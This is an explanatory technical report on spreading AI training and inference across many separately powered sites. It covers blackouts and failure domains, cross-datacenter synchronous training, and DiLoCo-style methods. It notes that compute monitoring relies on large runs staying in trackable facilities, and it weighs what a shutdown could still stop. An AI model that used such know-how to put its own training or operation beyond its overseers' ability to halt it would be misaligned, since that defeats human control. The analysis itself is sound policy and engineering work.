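# Spreading AI training and inference across many sites: how far it can go, and what a power cut would still stop

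## What a power cut reaches, and what training and running a model require

An AI language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which computers adjust during training and then use to produce text. Both stages take enormous amounts of arithmetic, and the leading developers do most of it on graphics processors (GPUs) in data centers. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a design that joins hundreds of thousands of GPUs on a single network. A data center like that stops when its electricity stops. Could a developer train or run a capable model across so many separately powered sites that no single power cut would stop the work? A site here is a place whose machines share one electricity supply, from a home with one gaming computer to a campus that draws a gigawatt.

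Operators care about the answer because they want their services to survive accidents, while governments care because it affects their oversight of AI. The research institute Epoch AI notes in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that many proposals for monitoring and regulating AI depend on large training runs staying in big facilities, or in groups of facilities linked by dedicated fiber, where the computing power is easy to track.

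### How far one cut reaches

The smallest power cut that matters to a data center shuts down a single building. On 1 March 2026 objects struck an Amazon Web Services data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. According to Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* (2026), the fire department shut off the facility's power, including its generators, and Amazon at first reported that its other zones in the region were working normally. Amazon builds these zones to fail independently, but Reuters' *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'* (2026) reported that two clusters eventually lost power and that recovery would take at least a day. A failure domain is everything that one event switches off together, and dispersal means placing the machines that train or run a model in several of these domains. The Emirates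 case suggests some caution about where an operator draws the boundaries between them.

A substation failure can cut power to a wider area. In March 2025 a transformer fire at North Hyde, west of London, cut supply to 66,919 homes and businesses and closed Heathrow Airport for most of a day. NESO, the operator of Britain's electricity system, found that three data centers also lost power but kept running on backup generators. Heathrow had three independent supply points, but its internal network needed all three to keep some critical systems running, and staff needed an estimated 10 to 12 hours to reconfigure it. Separate supplies protect a system only if it can keep working when any one of them fails, and the same is true of a model spread over three sites.

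Whole regions can also lose power. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of continental Spain and Portugal blacked out. It was the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. Voltage rose and generators disconnected, which drove the voltage higher still. The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The lines to the rest of Europe then tripped. Apart from a brief disruption in a small corner of France, the rest of the European system had no significant disturbance.

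A cascade of this type can reach no further than the synchronous grid, a power network whose generators all run in step, so that a disturbance can spread across it. Spain and Portugal belong to the Continental Europe Synchronous Area, the largest part of a European system that ENTSO-E (2026) calls the largest interconnected grid in the world. The mainland United States has three such networks, which EIA's *U.S. electric system is made up of interconnections and balancing authorities* (2016) describes as largely independent, with limited transfers between them. The Eastern Interconnection covers the land east of the Rocky Mountains and part of northern Texas, the Western Interconnection runs from the Rockies west, and ERCOT serves most of Texas.

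How dispersed a set of sites is therefore depends on the extent of the outage. Microsoft's Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta share no substation, but both are on the Eastern Interconnection. Adding a site in Texas or Oregon would put some of the machines out of reach of any disturbance confined to that grid. The Iberian blackout affected much less than a whole synchronous grid, so losing an entire one is a demanding worst case to plan for.

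### What batteries and generators change

A conventional data center has two layers of backup. Batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) power the machines for the first moments, and generators then take over for as long as their fuel lasts. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service in Northern Virginia, the world's busiest data center market, and about 3,800 megawatts of data center load switched from the grid to on-site backup. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and neighboring states, said the load left in two waves. The loss of the first 2,970 megawatts raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect.

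Those data centers disconnected because their protection systems reacted to a fault that the grid had cleared correctly, not because of a power cut. A smaller incident of the same kind occurred in July 2024, when about 1,500 megawatts of load disconnected. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, traced it to voltage-sensitive loads. Backup power worked both times, but many separately owned buildings responded to a single fault within moments of each other, so separate ownership is a poor guide to whether data centers will fail independently.

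Some of the newest AI sites leave out backup power. Microsoft chose Atlanta for its reliable grid supply and saves money and construction time there by not installing on-site generation or uninterruptible power supplies for the GPUs. The company says the site can reach 99.99 percent availability, or roughly 53 minutes of outage a year. It installs energy storage to smooth the swings in demand that large training jobs cause, but a long regional blackout would still stop the GPUs.

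During a power cut, a site with generators can run only as long as its fuel lasts. Iberian supply was nearly fully restored by 07:00 the next morning, more than 18 hours after the collapse, according to a report from the German university FAU (2025). A site without enough fuel for that long would have gone down partway through. In the Emirates, more fuel would not have helped, because the fire department switched off the generators too. Backup power protects against grid failures but does little against an event at the building itself, or against someone with the authority to shut the building down.

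### What the machines do

In each training step, the machines take a batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and run it forward through the model's layers to predict each next token. They then run a second pass backward through the layers, as OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks* explains. This pass calculates how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to each parameter would alter the error. The resulting list of numbers, one per parameter, is called the gradient. The machines use it to update the parameters, and the next batch runs through the updated model.

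Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 updates to train on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million. Each update builds on the last, so different sites cannot simply take different parts of the sequence. Larger batches would reduce the number of updates, but only up to what Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calls the critical batch size. Beyond that, extra tokens add little to the accuracy of the gradient.

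Running a trained model, called inference, does not change its weights. A machine loads the weights into memory, reads the user's prompt and generates output one token at a time, as Bhatele and Nichols describe in their university lecture slides. It also stores intermediate results for every token it has read. This key-value cache can reach 8 gigabytes for a text of about 8,000 tokens in a mid-sized model. A power cut erases the cache and the weights in memory, but the weights remain on disk, and another machine with a copy of them can rebuild the cache by rereading the text.

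### Counting the arithmetic

The standard measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025), in the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model*, derive a simple estimate in the chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*. Most of the work consists of multiplying by matrices of parameters. To pass one token through a matrix, the machine performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs twice as much, because it computes one gradient for the matrix and another for the matrix's input, which the layer before it needs. That gives 2 + 4 = 6:

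training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model of 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP, usually written 6e22. INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet, had this many parameters and used this many tokens. Inference needs only the forward pass, so the same model uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each token it reads or writes.

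Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, has a peak speed of 3.6e17 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI assumes that training uses about 30 percent of the peak. At that rate, one rack would complete a 6e22 FLOP run like INTELLECT-1 in six or seven days. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest run it knew of at the time, took about 5e26 FLOP. Completing that in 100 days would take about 540 racks and around 100 megawatts. The smaller run could fit in a single room, so spreading it across sites would be optional, but spreading a run the size of Grok 4 is a serious engineering problem.

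The formula omits part of the computation for attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. That part grows with the length of the text, but in a large model it dominates only beyond roughly 64,000 tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3 uses about one in eighteen, which lowers its estimate from 6e25 to about 3e24 FLOP. Its machines must still store all 671 billion parameters and exchange updates to them, so a model that needs relatively little arithmetic can still need a lot of communication.

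### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second, and latency is how long a signal takes to cross it. The table gives typical values. Its last column shows how long each link would take to send one gradient of the 10-billion-parameter model (20 gigabytes at 16 bits per number).

| Link | Bandwidth | Latency | Time to send the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU to GPU inside a rack | 7,200 Gbps each way | under 1 microsecond | 0.02 seconds |
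| GPU to GPU across racks | 800 Gbps | under 1 microsecond per hop | 0.2 seconds |
| Long-distance fiber (a whole transatlantic cable) | 200,000 Gbps | 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km | under 0.001 seconds, plus latency |
| Business internet line | 10 Gbps | 100 milliseconds | 16 seconds |
| Home internet line, upload | 0.06 Gbps | tens of milliseconds or more | 44 minutes |

NVIDIA gives the rack figure of 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU, counting both directions. Microsoft reports the 800 gigabits per second between racks, and the long-distance and internet values come from Epoch AI. A long-distance link can carry more data than the wiring inside a rack if a company pays for enough fiber, while a home line is about 120,000 times slower than a GPU's connection to its neighbors. More spending cannot remove latency in the same way, because light in fiber takes about 24 milliseconds to cover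 4,800 kilometers. That delay is negligible for an exchange every few seconds but crippling for thousands of small exchanges per second.

### Dividing one model's work among machines

In data parallelism, each group of machines, or learner, holds the whole model and computes a gradient from its share of the batch. The learners then average their gradients and apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. The traffic per update depends on the size of the model, not on the number of tokens in the batch. Epoch AI calculates that plain data parallelism over home internet connections would need about 8 days of transmission per update for a model like DeepSeek-V3, and about 5,000 years for the whole training run. If a learner loses power, no part of the model is lost, because the other learners hold full copies.

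Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers between machines, so no machine needs enough memory for the whole model. Each machine passes its results to the next, and during training gradients travel back along the same chain. The traffic grows with the number of tokens. If a model has 16 billion parameters and represents each token by 4,096 numbers, then at 16 bits per number each link between two machines carries about 8 kilobytes per token in each direction. A batch of 4 million tokens therefore sends about as much data each way across a link as one full gradient. Larger models need less traffic relative to their computation, because traffic grows in proportion to the width of the layers and arithmetic grows with the square of the width. But the chain halts if one machine loses power, unless another holds the same layers. Developers also split individual matrices between GPUs (tensor parallelism),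 which requires the GPUs to exchange data so often that it is best done over the fast links within a site.

Both methods make the machines depend on each other throughout training, but a finished model's weights are a file that can be copied to each site. At 8 bits per parameter, the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 9 minutes to send over a business internet line and about 25 hours over a home upload line, and each site has to receive them only once. After that, any site with enough memory can run its copy without the others, and a power cut at one site removes only that site's share of the service.

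## Synchronous training across data centers joined by dedicated fiber

Training is harder to spread over several sites than inference because every update depends on gradients from all the machines. The most direct approach, synchronous training, keeps the ordinary training procedure and connects the sites with enough fiber to exchange full gradients at every step. The sites usually divide the work by data parallelism, and each one waits for the others' gradients before updating its weights.

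### How sites combine their gradients

The sites combine their gradients in an operation called all-reduce. It starts with a different list of numbers at each site and ends with the sum of all the lists at every site. In a ring all-reduce, each site exchanges data only with its two neighbors, so the links to one central point don't have to carry all the traffic.

Epoch AI describes a version in which data moves both ways around the ring. With 23 sites, the software cuts each gradient into 23 chunks. For each chunk, the sites form a chain. The site at one end sends its numbers to its neighbor, which adds its own and passes the running sum along, while a second running sum starts from the other end. The two sums meet at the middle site, which sends the total back out in both directions. Each chunk has a different middle site, so all the links stay busy. Each link carries 22/23 of a gradient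 in each direction. Adding sites brings that fraction closer to one but never above it, so a larger ring does not need faster links.

The sites do not have to be the same size. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) suggest giving a campus with 75,000 GPUs a batch about 75 percent as large as that of a campus with 100,000, so that both finish at about the same time, and weighting the gradients accordingly when averaging them.

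That timing matters because the sum is incomplete until the last site has added its numbers. Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow part holds up the whole job and leaves the other GPUs idle. According to Patel and colleagues, a single chip that runs 10 percent slow slows the whole run by the same amount. In one ByteDance run, a growing number of slightly slow chips cut the speed from 40 to 30 percent of the hardware's peak, and the speed recovered only after engineers removed those chips and restarted the run.

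If the sites compute first and communicate afterward, the time for one update is:

time per step = compute time + propagation delay + data size ÷ bandwidth

Compute time is that of the slowest site. Propagation delay is the time light takes to travel through the fiber, about 5 microseconds per kilometer. The last term is the time it takes to send the gradient onto the link. The formula gives a worst case, because the backward pass finishes the model's last layers first and the machines can start sending those gradients while they compute the rest.

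Over ordinary long-distance connections, communication can take up most of each training step. Palak, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training*, spread six GPUs over three data centers and added artificial delay to the links. At 40 milliseconds of delay, each training step took more than 15 times as long as it did inside one data center, and communication accounted for at least 93 percent of that time. The training software used a single internet connection between each pair of machines, and the speed of that connection fell from 1,220 megabits per second at 10 milliseconds of delay to 293 at 40. By their formula for a one-way ring, exchanging gradients for 412 million parameters (one layer of their smaller test model) would take about 37 seconds at the lower speed. Opening several connections at once raised the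 speed to 5 gigabits per second, which would cut the exchange to about 2 seconds.

Researchers disagree about whether synchronous training over long distances is practical, partly because they assume different link capacities. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) calls it infeasible over long, low-capacity links because the machines would idle for too long, and proposes adding devices inside the network that sum the updates on the way. The argument for synchronous training rests on links with very high capacity, which large AI companies can buy.

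### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI estimated what such links would have to handle in a training run about 100 times larger than Grok 4's. It picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data center beside each one. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would connect the data centers. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and hold 3.7 million GPUs.

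The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. By the formula from the previous section, training takes 6 × 4 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹⁵, or about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The cluster could complete this in 100 days at 30 percent of its peak speed.

The time sites have to communicate depends on the critical batch size, the point beyond which extra tokens barely improve the gradient. Developers want the largest useful batch because it lets more machines work between exchanges. If the batch cannot grow, adding machines shortens the compute time per step but not the communication time, so communication takes a larger share. Bergsma and colleagues proposed that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. Epoch AI drew on their work, which gives a batch of 1.1 billion tokens for 2,000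 trillion tokens of training data.

| Quantity | Value | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | 1.8 million | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch |
| Compute time per batch | 4.8 seconds | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million updates |
| Propagation delay | 24 milliseconds | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km |
| Size of one gradient | 1.15 petabits | 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits |
| Time to send it | 190 milliseconds | 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second |
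| Total time per step | about 5 seconds | 4.8 + 0.024 + 0.19 |

Synchronizing the sites adds about 0.22 seconds to each batch. Even if none of that overlaps with computation, a 100-day run would take less than five extra days.

The links between neighboring sites would need 30 times the capacity of the MAREA transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that connecting the sites would cost only about $410 million. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the computers about $150 billion. Fiber for the whole ring accounts for about $290 million of the network cost, and switches at the 23 sites account for the other $120 million. Most of the fiber cost is for digging the trench, at about $53,000 per kilometer, while the 120 fiber pairs inside it add only $6,700 per kilometer.

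Epoch AI leaves amplifiers out of its estimate, expecting them to add less than $5 million, and its cost list has no entry for the optical transmitters that put data onto long-distance fiber. At 800 gigabits per second per channel, the ring would need roughly 345,000 transmitters. At a hypothetical $10,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 billion, several times the original estimate for the network but under 2 percent of the cost of the buildings and computers.

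### What the example takes for granted

The most important extrapolation is the batch size. The example assumes that a batch about 17 times larger than DeepSeek-V3's 63 million tokens would still be efficient. If the useful batch stayed at 63 million tokens, the run would need about 32 million updates, each with only 0.27 seconds of compute, and synchronization would add nearly 80 percent to the training time. If DeepSeek's batch were scaled up by the square-root rule, to about 730 million tokens, synchronization would add roughly 7 percent.

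The model is also far larger than any whose training details are public. Epoch AI compares it with Llama 4 Behemoth, a Meta model with 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. The example assumes that engineers have solved the problem of coordinating hundreds of thousands of GPUs inside each site. But it is more demanding than practice in one respect, because the whole cluster does only pretraining, which requires the most communication between sites. Developers would actually spend much of the compute on tasks that are easier to split up, such as generating synthetic data.

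Real networks also lose data when traffic collides. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when gradients from another data center arrive during heavy local traffic. Congestion control usually relies on signals from the receiver, which take several milliseconds to reach a distant sender. By then the network has already dropped many packets. In the paper's simulations, storing the overflow in spare buffers at the destination shortened training steps by up to 14 percent. A developer who ignored the problem could therefore lose more time to congestion than Epoch AI allows for all synchronization.

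*GeoPipe* (2025) avoids data loss in another way, using an optical network designed to lose no packets and keep delay constant. Its testbed joined 64 Huawei accelerators in three data centers. A testbed of that size can show that the technique works, but a cluster with millions of GPUs has far more opportunities for congestion.

Epoch AI thinks the 23-site run is technically feasible but does not expect companies to choose it while they can still build one large campus. Every link adds a point of failure, and engineers would have to redesign scheduling and backups. The builder would need permits in many states and skilled workers at each site. A single campus can also run any training method that works across sites, as well as future methods that might need faster communication.

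The main reason to spread training across sites is to get enough electricity. In the United States, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities are reluctant to build transmission lines for a single very large customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to link several large sites once they want more than 10 gigawatts in total. Surviving a power cut would be a side benefit at best, and all 23 plants in the example are on the same synchronous grid.

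### Nvidia's test between Chicago and Ashburn

NVIDIA has tested synchronous training over a distance of about 1,000 kilometers. It trained the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on 3,072 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Chicago, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The two sites together achieved over 96 percent of the single site's throughput. The GPUs ran at 49 percent of their peak speed, compared with 51 percent at the single site.

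The software limits traffic on the long link by keeping tensor parallelism within each site and favoring data or pipeline parallelism between sites. It also combines gradients in three stages. First, the GPUs in each data center add up their gradients, leaving each GPU with the site's total for one small part of the model. Next, each GPU exchanges its part with its counterpart in the other city, so the long link carries one combined gradient per site, however many GPUs the site has. Finally, the GPUs in each data center share the finished parts with one another.

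The software also breaks the exchange into small pieces and sends them while the GPUs are still computing, which hides most of the delay. At 16 bits per number, the two sites would have to send each other about 680 gigabytes for every update, so the result also depended on a fast connection. NVIDIA reports the delay but not the link's bandwidth, so it is hard to tell how much capacity another developer would need to repeat the result.

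The test is good evidence that distance alone does not rule out synchronous training. However, it used less than a thousandth of the GPUs in Epoch AI's example, and the company that ran it sells the hardware and develops the software. The test measured speed under normal conditions and did not examine what would happen if one city lost power.

NVIDIA's measurements also provide a check on Epoch AI's figure for propagation delay. At 5 microseconds per kilometer, a signal should travel 1,000 kilometers and back in 10 milliseconds, but NVIDIA measured 21. Cables rarely follow a straight line, and the equipment along the way adds delay. If the delay on Epoch AI's ring grew by the same proportion, it would rise from 24 to about 50 milliseconds. Synchronization would then take roughly 240 milliseconds, just within the 250 that Epoch AI allows.

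A developer could use the same approach to reach other grids. Doubling the capacity of the links would cut the sending time to about 95 milliseconds. That would allow a ring of more than 14,000 kilometers, long enough to include Texas and the West Coast, even at the slower speed NVIDIA measured. The 43-millisecond round trip between the coasts is less than 1 percent of a 5-second step, though Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. The delay becomes a serious obstacle only if the sites have to exchange data many times per step, or if steps are much shorter than Epoch AI assumes.

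### What developers have trained across sites

Google disclosed in 2023 that it had trained Gemini across multiple data centers. According to its paper on the first Gemini models, each copy of the model ran on a group of 4,096 of Google's own TPU chips, and the groups trained synchronously using data parallelism. According to Epoch AI, Google used a similar method for Gemini 2.5, but in buildings close to one another. Epoch AI suspects there were two to four buildings, possibly on one campus in Ohio, and estimates that they drew between 20 and 200 megawatts.

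The distances matter because nearby buildings can share a power supply. Patel and colleagues report that Google's training software can split a run between campuses in one region. In Iowa and Nebraska, three of Google's sites are about 15 miles apart and a fourth is about 50 miles away. Campuses that far apart may well have different substations, but a regional blackout could easily reach all four. Gemini shows that synchronous training across data centers works in production, but not that anyone has trained a leading model across separate grids.

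OpenAI has said less about GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said the company needed more compute than one cluster could provide and "had to go to multicluster training", according to a transcript in *GPT 4.5*, a set of online technical notes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* adds only that the model was trained on Microsoft Azure supercomputers. A cluster is a group of machines on one fast network, and a single campus can contain several. These statements therefore show that OpenAI used more than one cluster, but not whether the clusters were in different cities or even different buildings.

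Microsoft has disclosed much more about its connections between sites. Its Fairwater data center in Atlanta began operating in October 2025. Microsoft joined it to the Fairwater site in Wisconsin with a dedicated fiber network called the AI WAN, for which it laid or acquired 120,000 miles of fiber. The company says it had to spread the work over different locations because of the availability of land and power. In June 2026, Microsoft announced that the Wisconsin site was fully operational (w.media, *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule*, 2026). ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине*, a Russian trade report from the same month, describes the two sites as one distributed system for the most demanding models.

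Microsoft has connected its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, but it doesn't name a model trained across both in either of its two announcements. When the company introduced the network, a general manager for Azure infrastructure described it as "a network of sites supporting that one job", and Microsoft says the design can support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. It also says the network lets it assign different kinds of work to different sites. For example, Atlanta could generate synthetic data while Wisconsin trains a model on it. The sites would then exchange files from time to time instead of gradients every few seconds, and one could keep working for a while if the other lost power.

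This distinction matters more in Atlanta because the site has no backup power for its GPUs and does not use dual-corded distribution, in which two separate circuits feed each machine. Its energy storage is meant to smooth the swings in demand that synchronous training creates. GPUs working in step draw full power while they compute and less while they wait for data, so a large cluster's demand can swing by hundreds of megawatts. To reduce the swings, Microsoft also runs extra work during the quiet periods and has the GPUs limit their own power use. Microsoft took these measures to protect the grid and does not present them as backup power for the GPUs.

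### When one site goes dark

If one site loses power during ordinary synchronous training, its gradients never arrive, so the all-reduce cannot finish. The other sites stop too, even though they still have power. Patel and colleagues describe the same weakness inside a single cluster, where one failed GPU can force 100,000 to restart from the last saved copy of the model.

Spreading a run over more sites therefore makes interruptions more likely unless developers prepare for them. Suppose each of Epoch AI's 23 sites had the 99.99 percent availability that Microsoft claims for Atlanta, and outages were independent. A single site would be down for about 14 minutes in a 100-day run. The 23 sites together would have about five and a half hours of outages, each of which would stop the whole run, and restarting would take additional time. Five and a half hours is still a small part of 100 days,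 so a long outage at one site is the more serious risk. If a local power failure shut one site down for a week, a plain synchronous run would lose the whole week.

Tootoonchian said that OpenAI's system for GPT-4.5 was already at the edge of what its engineers could keep up with, and that the next tenfold increase in scale would require better fault tolerance. Since the other sites still hold full copies of the model after a blackout, developers can program them to form a smaller ring and continue. Without that preparation, a power cut at the largest site in Epoch AI's example would remove 779 megawatts and leave more than 9 gigawatts of working machines idle.

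## Training with rare synchronization: DiLoCo and the methods built on it

Dedicated fiber lets distant sites exchange full gradients at every step, but few organizations own any. Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years for training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home internet lines covers the transmission alone. It assumes 32 bits for each number in the gradient and two transfers per update, one to send a gradient and one to receive the combined result, over a line that carries 60 megabits per second:

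2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Over 235,000 updates, that adds up to more than 5,000 years. By the same formula, finishing each exchange within 10 minutes would limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

A developer without a faster line can still exchange data less often or send fewer bits each time. Either change may make the finished model worse, because the learners no longer apply one exact, shared gradient at every step. Many of the methods now used for slow links descend from DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023.

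### One round of DiLoCo

In federated learning, many devices each train a copy of a model on their own data and combine the copies from time to time. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) adapted this idea to language models and to a small number of well-equipped learners. Each learner can be a whole data center, with ordinary synchronous training inside it. In the formulas below, M is the number of learners, H is the number of steps each takes alone, θ is the shared weights and θₘ is learner m's copy.

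1. Every learner starts from the shared weights: θₘ = θ.
2. Each learner takes H inner steps. In every step it draws a batch from its own portion of the data, computes the gradient g and updates its copy: θₘ ← AdamW(θₘ, g).
3. Each learner subtracts its new weights from the shared ones it started with. The result is its pseudo-gradient: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The learners average their pseudo-gradients, for example with a ring all-reduce: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
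5. Each learner applies the same outer step to the old shared weights, using Nesterov momentum: v ← μv + Δ, then θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv). The next round starts from the new θ.

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, sets the size of each parameter's step using running averages of its past gradients. The outer step is written here in its common textbook form, where v is a running total of past pseudo-gradients, μ determines how much of that total carries over to the next round, and η is the outer learning rate.

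Suppose a single weight starts a round at 1.00. One learner moves it to 0.90 and another to 0.96, so the pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.04 and their average is 0.07. With η = 1 and no momentum, the new shared weight would be 0.93, the average of the two copies. If instead v is 0.2 from earlier rounds, μ is 0.9 and η is 0.4, then v becomes 0.25, the outer step is 0.4 × (0.07 + 0.225) = 0.118, and the new weight is about 0.88. The weight has moved further than either learner moved it because earlier rounds pushed it in the same direction.

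Douillard and colleagues tried plain averaging (the classic federated method) and Adam as outer optimizers. Both performed poorly, and Nesterov momentum gave the best results.

Each exchange carries one number per parameter, as in ordinary data parallelism, but happens only once every H steps, so H = 500 cuts traffic 500-fold. The learners still have to wait for one another at each merge, so without special handling, a site that loses power stalls the others at the next one. Google DeepMind (2026) designed a variant called Decoupled DiLoCo to remove this weakness.

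The case for DiLoCo rests on experiments, with little theory behind it. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) note in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that the pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so standard arguments for why gradient descent works do not directly apply.

### The 2023 experiment

The first experiment used a model of 150 million parameters, tiny even then, and C4, a collection of web text. The researchers trained the model normally for 24,000 steps, then gave copies to eight learners for 128 rounds of 500 inner steps each. They measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

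| Method | Compute and data | Training time | Exchanges between learners | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learner | 1× | 1× | none | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism with a batch 8 times larger | 8× | 1× | 64,000 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with 8 learners | 8× | 1× | 128 | 15.02 |
| One learner, 8 times as many updates | 8× | 8× | none | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat data parallelism with the same compute and training time and 500 times less communication. The comparison somewhat favors DiLoCo, because an eightfold larger batch uses extra data inefficiently once the batch passes the critical size, and because the researchers tuned the outer optimizer but not the ordinary training settings. The last row shows what the same compute could achieve with no merging and eight times the training time. DiLoCo captured about 80 percent of the improvement from the single learner to that row, and data parallelism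 captured about 62 percent.

Douillard and colleagues also varied the number of inner steps between merges from 50 to 2,000. More frequent merging gave slightly better models. Merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 cut communication to a twentieth and raised perplexity by 2.9 percent. They used 500 steps for most of their tests.

In one DiLoCo experiment, each learner trained on a different group of similar documents, which was expected to make the copies of the model diverge. Training was slower at first than with randomly mixed data, but the final models were about equally good. This matters for sites in different countries, which may hold different data or be unable to share it.

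Adding learners helped less and less. Every learner in these tests took the same number of steps, so 64 learners used eight times as much compute as 8, but with the sorted data, perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96.

### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not the bandwidth needed for a quick merge. After the H inner steps, every learner sends a full model's worth of numbers at once, and all of them wait until the exchange finishes. Keeping that pause as short as one exchange in data parallelism requires an equally fast link, which then sits idle during the inner steps.

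*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments of three layers each and merges the fragments at different times. Suppose H is 100 and the model has two fragments. The learners merge the first at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between merges, so the total traffic is unchanged, but each burst carries half as much data. In the paper's 24-layer model, each fragment is an eighth of the whole, so the peak bandwidth falls eightfold.

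The second change lets the learners keep training while the data travels. A learner sends its pseudo-gradient for a fragment and goes on for a few more inner steps. When the average arrives, the learner applies the outer step to the old shared version of the fragment and blends the result with its own current version:

new fragment = α × own version + (1 − α) × merged version

With α = 0, the learner discards the changes it made to that fragment while waiting, and with α = 1, it uses none of the other learners' changes. At α = 0.5, the two versions count equally. Overlapping up to 10 steps raised the loss (the training error, from which perplexity is computed) by less than 0.2 percent. In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, overlapping more than five steps saved little additional time, so the researchers advise stopping at five.

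Overlap makes latency almost irrelevant. A training step in a large model takes several seconds, so if the learners can wait a whole step for the data, a few tenths of a second of delay in the fiber does not slow training. Learners can also run at different speeds. In one test, one learner received its merged fragment after one step and the other several steps later, and the loss barely changed up to a delay of five steps. A developer could therefore pair a site of older chips with a site of newer ones.

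FedPart, a rival method, also sends parts of the model in turn but freezes every layer that is not due for merging. Douillard and colleagues compared the two approaches on an 18-layer model, where FedPart keeps 15 layers frozen at any moment, and found that freezing raised the loss by 20 percent.

The main comparison between Streaming DiLoCo and data parallelism trained a model of 1 billion parameters on up to 250 billion tokens. Streaming DiLoCo took 100 inner steps between merges and sent each number in 4 bits. It exchanged about 11 terabytes, against 4,418 for data parallelism, a 400-fold reduction. Both models finished with a loss of 2.45. Streaming DiLoCo did slightly better on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (54.2 percent against 53.9), and worse on a set of easy science questions (41.9 against 44.2).

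The paper also estimates that on a link of 1 gigabit per second, data parallelism would take 1,097 hours and Streaming DiLoCo 8.75. The 1,097 hours is inconsistent with the traffic, since sending 4,418 terabytes at that speed would take nearly 10,000 hours. The terabyte total may cover several links, or the time estimate may assume a faster one. The ratio of the two times is safer to use than either time alone.

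In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo kept the machines computing 95 percent of the time on links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second. Data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second, respectively, to do the same. Streaming DiLoCo's requirement hardly grew with model size because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for sending data. The simulations did not include traffic inside each data center.

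These methods need extra memory. In ordinary training, a machine stores the weights and two running averages for AdamW. DiLoCo adds the old shared weights and the outer momentum, which makes five full-size sets of numbers instead of three. With streaming, the GPUs need the two extra sets only for the fragment about to merge, and ordinary computer memory can hold the rest. For a model of 100 billion parameters with 108 layers, the extra GPU memory is then about 2 percent.

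A more serious limitation is that the main experiments used only two learners. Their results are good evidence for a developer with two data centers but much weaker evidence for a network of hundreds.

### Fewer bits per update

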